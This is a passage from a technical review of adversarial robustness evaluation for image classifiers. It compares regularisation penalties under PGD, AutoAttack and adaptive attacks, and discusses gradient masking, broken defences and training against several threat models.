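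They also tested other architectures on AutoAttack examples generated against ResNet-18 networks. When the ResNet-18 was trained with PGD, a DenseNet121 kept 94.65% of its correct predictions if trained with SCP and 92.94% if trained with TRADES. A vision transformer kept 93.10% with SCP and 91.68% with TRADES. Such small differences between high accuracies are weak evidence of how the two methods compare under direct attack.

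### Eigenvalues after training

The eigenvalues in the last column of the table provide a test of the idea behind all these methods. SCP has by far the lowest median, and 45% of images have an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 under SCP, compared with 34% under PGD training and 24% under TRADES. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that SCP flattens the most sensitive direction.

The two networks with the lowest median eigenvalues are also the two most robust, but otherwise the eigenvalue predicts robustness poorly. The median for TRADES is twice that for PGD training, yet TRADES is 2.6 points more robust. SPP's median is four times SCP's, but their robustness differs by only 0.3 points. TRADES has the largest median of the six, even though its penalty reduces to the quadratic form in $G_x$ for small changes.

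Differences in confidence would explain this pattern. TRADES can lower its penalty by making clean predictions less confident, which raises the softmax part of $G_x$. SCP applies ordinary cross-entropy to clean images, which encourages confident predictions and so lowers the softmax part. SCP's small eigenvalues may therefore come from saturated predictions, from logits that respond less to the image, or from both. Measuring the Jacobian of the logits and the gap between the top two logits for the same images would distinguish these explanations, but Wei and colleagues report neither.

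## Whether the gains survive stronger and adaptive attacks

A saturated softmax can lower the eigenvalues of $G_x$ without making a network more robust, and it can also make an attack miss adversarial examples that exist. A penalty can therefore raise accuracy under attack without reducing the number of adversarial examples. Several of the gains reported for penalties were measured using PGD with 40 steps or fewer, which often cannot distinguish a robust network from one whose adversarial examples are just harder to find.

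### How attacks fail

An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries don't weaken it unless rounding turns them into exact zeros. In single-precision arithmetic, a class whose logit is more than about 100 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, and its term drops out of the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly all gradient entries were zero in a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack on the cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted class, made PGD far more effective. Other attacks lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

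An attack with too few steps or restarts can be just as misleading. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed three penalties on logits. Two of them need no attack during training: clean logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing and attacked it with PGD at the usual budget of 0.3. Accuracy was 70.6% under 40 steps of size 0.01. It fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and to 5.0% with 10,000 random restarts. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error.

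An attack can also fail because its loss is unsuitable for finding errors. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, the change that maximises cross-entropy causes no error, although another allowed change does. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call such a loss inconsistent in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and trace several failed evaluations to it. Running the attack for more steps does not help, because even a perfect optimiser would end up at an image the model classifies correctly.

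### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- One-step attacks cause more errors than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks cause more errors than white-box attacks.
- Some images survive even when the size of the change is unlimited.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
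- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Athalye and colleagues studied thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. But examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack is strong. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Among the penalties, Yin and Ruan's MART network shows a different warning sign, because the one-step FGSM attack lowered its accuracy more than the iterative PGD-7 attack did.

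The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice in work on randomised defences. With logit squeezing, a sign can disappear while the measured accuracy is still far too high. Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, and it left 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. The black-box sign is therefore present, because SPSA is the stronger attack. PGD with larger steps lowers accuracy to 39.0%, which removes the sign, but that figure is still 34 points too high.

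### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that an evaluation would not depend on how well someone tuned the attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. This exposes defences that withstand PGD only when its step size is badly chosen.

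The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second maximises the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the loss is positive only when the network is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the DLR is $-0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ for logits of 20, 10 and 0. The correct class's coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient shrinks from $-0.335$ to $-0.00005$. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes.

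The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the budget. It relies on gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which makes it useful against networks whose output changes abruptly. It tries random changes, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 queries.

These CIFAR-10 results from Croce and Hein show why the mixture matters. The second row is the saturated network described above. The k-winners network sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, so its predictions are discontinuous. JARN trains the input gradient to look like a natural image.

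| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| JARN | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

For TRADES, the targeted DLR attack alone would have given almost the same robust accuracy as all four attacks combined. For the k-winners network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack found more than either version of Auto-PGD.

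Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss across 43 deterministic networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 54.84% at the best fixed step size. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more on average than the automatic step size.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 deterministic networks had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The exception was a network trained with local linearity regularisation, which scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%. Qin, Martens and colleagues had tested it using a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

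A small drop in robust accuracy does not count against a defence. Compared with earlier published figures, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, TRADES lost 3.4, and the two CURE networks, which have low input curvature, lost 2.6 and 2.9. CURE's robustness therefore holds up about as well as that of adversarial training, though it is lower (38.50% for the wider network, compared with 44.04% for PGD training).

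### What AutoAttack misses

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the usual benchmark, but AutoAttack's designers presented it as a minimum test. In their own tests, when they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the k-winners network's accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half its accuracy under the standard version.

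Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe how attacks can fail even when gradients are neither zero nor random. Many attacks maximise the margin $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong logit and $z_y$ is the correct one. Each logit contributes a term to the margin's gradient, and one term can outweigh the other. Suppose the input is a single number, the correct logit has a slope of $-3$, and the rival logit has a slope of $-1$. The margin then has a slope of 2, so the attack increases the input. If the correct logit soon levels off above its rival, the attack ends without causing a misclassification. Decreasing the input would have raised the rival logit, and an adversarial example may lie in that direction.

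Their margin decomposition attack spends the first 20 of 100 steps on one logit alone, alternating between the two logits from one restart to the next. It uses the remaining 80 steps on the full margin. Three of the 17 defences they tested, all of which use label smoothing, lost between 22 and 28 points compared with PGD. To check the cause, they trained a WideResNet-34-10 with and without strong label smoothing (a parameter of 0.5):

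| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary + label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD training + label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appears to add 5.8 points to PGD training, but the better attack removes the whole gain. This is relevant to Shen and colleagues' sum-of-$1/p$ penalty because it acts like even stronger label smoothing.

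Ma and colleagues also name input-gradient regularisation as a cause, but their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from JARN combined with one-step adversarial training, where the new attack reduced accuracy to 17.32%, only 2 points lower than PGD did (19.36%). They did not test a plain penalty on the gradient's norm. An attack on the ordinary margin left the same network with 50.15% accuracy, so replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss does not always make an attack stronger, and a sound test needs both losses.

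These results are strong evidence against PGD but only weak evidence against AutoAttack, which already avoids most of the problem by using nine target classes. Ma and colleagues combined their attack with three others and tested the ensemble on the same 17 networks, where its largest improvement over AutoAttack was 0.40 points. The ensemble also leaves out Square Attack, so it would probably do worse than AutoAttack on a discontinuous network such as k-winners.

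Another response is to choose the attacks with a search procedure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) does with AutoAttack's components. This can make an evaluation stronger or reduce the compute it needs, but the search is still limited to a fixed set of attacks. An attack written for a specific defence can find more adversarial examples, as one did for the filtering module on the RobustBench leaderboard.

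### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known collapse of a penalty is that of adversarial logit pairing, the third method of Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. In the form that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, analysed, it minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(z(x),z(x+\delta^*)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance between logits and $\delta^*$ comes from an attack on the label. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. No other defence had come close on photographs of that size.

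Engstrom and colleagues first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, which lowered the accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Under targeted attacks, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released networks are not robust to these attacks, but the original 27.9% figure remains unverified.

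Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found that the penalty sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the image. PGD then needed more steps to climb out, but it still reached an error. Three features of the objective make this outcome easier:

- The main loss uses clean images, so nothing directly requires the network to label an attacked image correctly.
- The training attack aims at a chosen wrong class, whereas the worst case for the defender is any error at all.
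- The penalty compares logits only at the point where the training attack stopped. If the surface traps the attack early, the two sets of logits are similar and the penalty is small.

TRADES avoids the mismatch in the last point, since its attack maximises the same divergence that its penalty measures.

Shrinking the logits also lowers the penalty. If $D$ is the squared distance, halving all the logits cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any decision. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues on this basis that logit pairing works partly by penalising logit scale, and so is related to logit squeezing. This explains how the penalty can fall without any gain in robustness, but not why the loss surface becomes bumpy, since smaller logits do not by themselves make an attack get stuck.

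Mosbach and colleagues tested the method more fairly by also combining it with adversarial training, as Kannan and colleagues had recommended. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. "Half adversarial" means that half of each training batch was adversarial.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
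| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial + pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial + pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing looks like the best defence in the table under 10-step PGD, but it gives almost no protection under the strongest attack. Adversarial logit pairing stays about 3 points ahead of half-adversarial training. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about one point, so the advantage is probably real, but it disappears when all the training images are adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, pairing added 4.1 points to half-adversarial training and 0.2 to fully adversarial training.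 The accuracy of one released Tiny ImageNet model fell from 31.8% under the weak attack to 3.6% under a stronger one.

### Surveys of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that inevitably results from a defence's design. They distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

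The two defences that survived, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and cascade adversarial training, both used adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training trains on examples made for an earlier network and adds a penalty that keeps clean and adversarial logits close. It survived because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

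Two years later, nearly every new defence came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Most of the thirteen change what happens at test time, but two change only the training objective and so are relevant to penalties. One rewards the members of an ensemble for making diverse predictions, and the other replaces the softmax cross-entropy. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the two versions of the diversity penalty at a budget of 0.02, accuracy fell from the reported 34.0% and 30.4% to 1.02% and 0.00%. With the replacement loss, accuracy fell from 31.4% to 0.00% at 8/255. When that loss was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, slightly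 below that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, although that network was larger.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A regulariser is easier to attack than most defences, however, because at test time it affects only the network's weights. The network is still an ordinary differentiable one, so the attacker can compute its gradients directly and only has to adapt the loss, the scale of the logits, the step size and the starting points.

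Detectors need to be tested against attacks designed to evade them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined in an earlier study. Zhao and colleagues and Martin and Elster did not test their Fisher-information detectors against such attacks in their own papers. An attacker could try to cause an error while keeping the measured eigenvalues small.

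### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews evaluation methods, reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found gradient masking in TRADES for certain combinations of batch size, penalty weight and learning rate. This does not overturn the results for the published TRADES network, which AutoAttack tested directly. But some papers retrain TRADES as a baseline and test it only with PGD, which can greatly overstate its robustness, as it did in Yin and Ruan's SVHN experiments.

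Talluri also describes fast screening tools. One is a score based on how well a network's internal features separate the classes, which needs no attack and is about 30 times faster to compute than a PGD test. Its rankings agree with those of AutoAttack at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, meaning about nine in ten pairs of networks come out in the same order. The score is accurate enough to decide which networks to test first, but not to settle a difference of one or two points between penalties. The original study of the score covered only convolutional networks.

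Randomised defences have held up less well against stronger attacks. One of them, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) made its robustness collapse by computing the gradients correctly and drawing enough random samples.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of coupled oscillators without adversarial examples. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. Because the oscillators start in random states, they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. Under the same protocol, a purification method had scored 71.29%. They also tested the network with Square Attack, transferred examples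 and PGD with up to 100 steps. These are sensible checks, but a claim this surprising also needs an attack designed for the oscillators by someone trying to break them.

### A test for a Fisher-penalised network

Fisher penalties depend on the softmax as well as on the input gradient, so a test has to separate confidence from robustness. The following procedure is based on the failures above.

1. Divide the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and run the same cross-entropy attack each time. The network's decisions are identical in all four cases, so a large difference in accuracy exposes saturation. For a network with very low confidence, also multiply the logits by 10, which concentrates the gradient on the likeliest wrong class.
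2. Attack the margin $z_j-z_y$ for each wrong class $j$ in turn, and the DLR. Begin some of the runs on a single logit, as Ma and colleagues do.
3. Try several step sizes, then increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. A thousand images are enough for this stage.
4. Transfer examples from a PGD-trained network of the same design and run Square Attack. If either breaks many images that survived the direct attacks, the gradients are misleading.
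5. Raise the budget in stages until accuracy reaches zero, and enlarge the steps along with it. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no deterministic classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.
6. Train a baseline on the same network and data, for the same time, with equal effort spent on weight decay and the choice of checkpoint. Run every attack on it as well.

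An image should count as robust only if it survives all the attacks. The evaluation can include the one-step spectral attack but should never rely on it alone, because this attack follows the direction that the penalty flattens.

A second baseline, label smoothing, would show whether Fisher information contributes anything. When tuned to give the same average confidence as the penalised network, label smoothing reproduces the penalty's effect on the softmax without measuring sensitivity to the input. If the smoothed network is equally robust, the Fisher term has added only a change in confidence.

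Measuring small gains also requires enough data. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set. FIRE and TRADES typically differ by one point in comparisons, so measuring the difference requires the full test set and several trained networks.

### The penalties compared

The table lists each apparent gain next to the strongest relevant test. Unless noted otherwise, the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The AutoAttack results for TRADES, JARN, CURE, local linearity and ensemble diversity are from Croce and Hein, and both MART results are from Ma and colleagues. Shi-Garrier and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the sum of $1/p$.

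| Penalty | Apparent gain | Attack behind it | AutoAttack or adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4%, PGD training 47.0% | PGD, 1,000 steps for TRADES | Held: 53.1%, PGD training 44.0% |
| MART | 55.8%, TRADES 55.0% | PGD, 100 steps | Reversed: 50.9%, TRADES 52.5% |
| Fisher–Rao distance (FIRE) | 51.5%, retrained TRADES 50.5% | AutoAttack | Same test, but TRADES with its original settings had 52.1% |
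| Logit squeezing, 16/255 | 27.0%, ordinary training 0.0% | PGD, 10 steps | Lost: 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, ImageNet, 16/255 | 27.9%, PGD training 1.5% | Targeted PGD | Lost: 0.6% for the released model |
| Ensemble diversity, budget 0.02 | 34.0% | Its designers' own test | Lost: 1.0% |
| JARN | 15.5% | Its designers' own test | Lost: 0.3% |
| Gradient norm, ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.6%, ordinary training 0.0% | AutoAttack | Same test; adaptive attack untested |
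| Curvature (CURE) | 41.4%, ordinary training 0.0% | PGD-20 | Mostly held: 38.5% |
| Local linearity | 52.8% | PGD, 180 restarts | Held: 52.8% |
| LOAT (LORE version) with MART | +3.2 points | PGD-40 | Mostly lost: +0.2 points |
| Virtual adversarial training | Fewer errors than ordinary training | Its own one-step attack | Untested |
| Sum of $1/p$, MNIST | Larger changes needed | Nine attacks | Reversed: 0.03%, ordinary training 10.4% |
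| Partial isometry, MNIST | Ahead of PGD training at large budgets | PGD-40 | Reversed: 22.2%, PGD training 95.4% |
| Structured confidence perturbation (SCP), $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 70.5%, TRADES 64.9% | AutoAttack | Same test; $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 untested |

The penalties that survived stronger attacks constrain the network's behaviour some distance from the clean image. TRADES and local linearity search the allowed perturbations for the worst value of the quantity they penalise, and CURE compares gradients at points a finite step apart. Logit squeezing and the sum of $1/p$ depend only on the size of the logits or probabilities, which a network can change without moving its decision boundaries. The gradient-norm penalty is an exception, because it acts only at the clean image and still did well under AutoAttack. However, its success depended on smooth activation functions, and it fell further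 behind adversarial training as the perturbation budget grew.

Among the methods based on Fisher information, FIRE has the soundest evidence, but its gain is about one point at most. SCP has the largest claimed gain, though its evidence also has the most obvious omission. Running standard AutoAttack on the SCP networks at their $\ell_\infty$ training budget would require no new method and could settle whether they suffer from catastrophic overfitting.

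## Whether the gains carry over to attacks not trained against

AutoAttack and adaptive attacks search harder for errors, but only within the kind and size of change that the defender planned for. An attacker outside a benchmark can make the change larger, spread it differently across the image, or do something that no norm describes well, such as rotating the image or shifting its colours. Robustness usually shrinks gradually as the allowed change grows, but it can disappear almost entirely when the norm or the kind of change is different.

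### A different norm

Besides budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker can then change 12 of the 3,072 values by their full range, or all of them by about 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every value by up to 8/255, for a total of up to 96.4. When the $\ell_1$ budget is between 8/255 and 96.4, neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

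Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a ResNet-18 trained only on $\ell_\infty$ examples. Its accuracy was 48.1% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 59.8% against $\ell_2$ and 7.7% against $\ell_1$. The $\ell_2$ test is the easiest of the three for a network trained this way, which is another reason not to treat SCP's $\ell_2$ results as evidence about $\ell_\infty$.

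Resisting perturbations bounded in one norm can even require the opposite of what another norm requires. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$), and many weak features, each Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label. Suppose there are 3,072 weak features and $\eta=0.036$.

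- A classifier that adds up the weak features is 97.7% accurate. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ reverses all their means and cuts this to 2.3%. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 hardly moves the sum.
- A classifier that reads only the strong feature is unaffected by the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. The $\ell_1$ attacker spends the whole budget on that feature, flips it, and reduces accuracy to zero.

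No classifier for this problem can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complex, so the proof makes a conflict plausible for photographs but does not prove that one exists.

In their CIFAR-10 networks, robustness transferred better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ than the other way. With budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 in $\ell_1$, a network trained on $\ell_1$ attacks was 53.4% accurate against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while one trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 71.0% accurate. The $\ell_\infty$ network's accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more harmful norm for each image.

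### A larger budget

A larger budget in the same norm allows every change that the smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, measured the drop with AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 fell from 47.5% to 28.1% when the budget rose to 12/255. Another, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, fell from 66.7% to 34.7% at 1.0. Both models kept roughly half of their robust accuracy.

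The same $\ell_2$ budget does much less harm on larger images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, doubling the budget lowered accuracy only from 85.0% to 79.1%. The $\ell_2$-trained network still had 0.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 12/255, because changes of that size in every pixel of a large photograph add up to a very large $\ell_2$ distance.

### A different kind of change

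Some attacks move pixels or alter colours, and no $\ell_p$ budget describes them well. StAdv shifts pixels by small distances, and ReColor changes the colours of the image. Both adjust the change to cause an error, as PGD does. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, ran these and other attacks on two adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks:

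| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Trained in $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Trained in $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| ReColor | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Simulated snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of twelve attacks for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives useful protection against recolouring but almost none against shifted pixels. This makes sense because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change far larger than the 8/255 bound.

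Robustness also carries over poorly between $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. Their $\ell_\infty$-trained network was 8.7% accurate when the attacker could choose between these changes and $\ell_\infty$ noise. A network trained on rotations and shifts had no $\ell_\infty$ robustness.

Ordinary corruptions such as blur are much milder than attacks, since nobody chooses them to fool the network. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports that a network trained against several norms had 75.5% average accuracy on common corruptions, but 26.1% when the attacker could choose among several attacks absent from training. Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand a new attack.

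### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change the defender can specify. Tramèr and Boneh run one attack per kind on each training image, then train either on the resulting example with the highest loss ("max") or on all of them ("avg"). The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack, can be far below its accuracy under each attack alone. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under one attack and 50% under another, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the failures overlap. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) works out the extreme cases, in which union accuracy can reach zero. Real networks trained on several norms come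 close to the upper limit, since most images tend to be classified correctly under all the attacks or none.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's max strategy reached 61.1% union accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$. If the norms did not conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of the specialised $\ell_1$ network. The jointly trained networks classified all their training examples correctly under attack, so the shortfall arose on new images.

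Results on MNIST were worse. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a network can resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.3 by ignoring any value below 0.3 in its first layer. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD fails to find these attacks. Networks trained on all three norms learned this thresholding and seemed robust in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ until gradient-free attacks cut their accuracy to about 50%. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking, at least for norms in which the masking helps.

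Running three attacks per image also nearly triples the computation needed for training. Multi steepest descent (MSD) lowers this to about twice the usual amount by computing one gradient per step and trying a step in each norm. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), picks one norm at random for each batch and needs no more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

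Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, alternates between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ and leaves out $\ell_2$. Linear classifiers show why this can be enough. Let a classifier with weights $w$ give a correctly classified input a score of $s>0$. An $\ell_1$ attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker by $\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. If neither causes an error, $s$ exceeds both amounts, so

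$$s^2>\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty\,\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty\ge\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The Euclidean distance to the boundary, $s/\|w\|_2$, is then more than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. For budgets of 12 and 8/255 this is 0.61, which exceeds the usual 0.5. For a nonlinear network, the guaranteed distance is only about 0.22, because some slightly larger $\ell_2$ changes lie outside both sets. Croce and Hein conjecture that real networks behave more like the linear case.

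They fine-tuned the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
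| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three epochs raise union accuracy by more than 30 points and lower $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The differences between E-AT, max and MSD are within the variation between runs, so E-AT's advantage is its speed. Accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks rises by 8 points even though E-AT never trains on $\ell_2$ examples.

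Later methods add penalties to this recipe. RAMP penalises the KL divergence between predictions on the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ adversarial versions of an image, using only images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack it already resists. Jiang and Singh report up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, compared with just over 51% for Croce and Hein's best network. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on weight statistics to RAMP and claims a further improvement.

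Union accuracy measures robustness only to attacks that use one kind of change at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that mix two kinds, such as a smaller rotation followed by weaker noise. Against a network trained on both rotations and $\ell_\infty$ noise, mixing the two lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing changes from two norms is provably no more damaging than the stronger of the two attacks alone, but mixing noise with rotation can be.

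### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are attacks limited by each of the three norms, ReColor, StAdv, elastic distortion, two attacks on JPEG compression, and one limited by LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person. No model had trained on all nine types.

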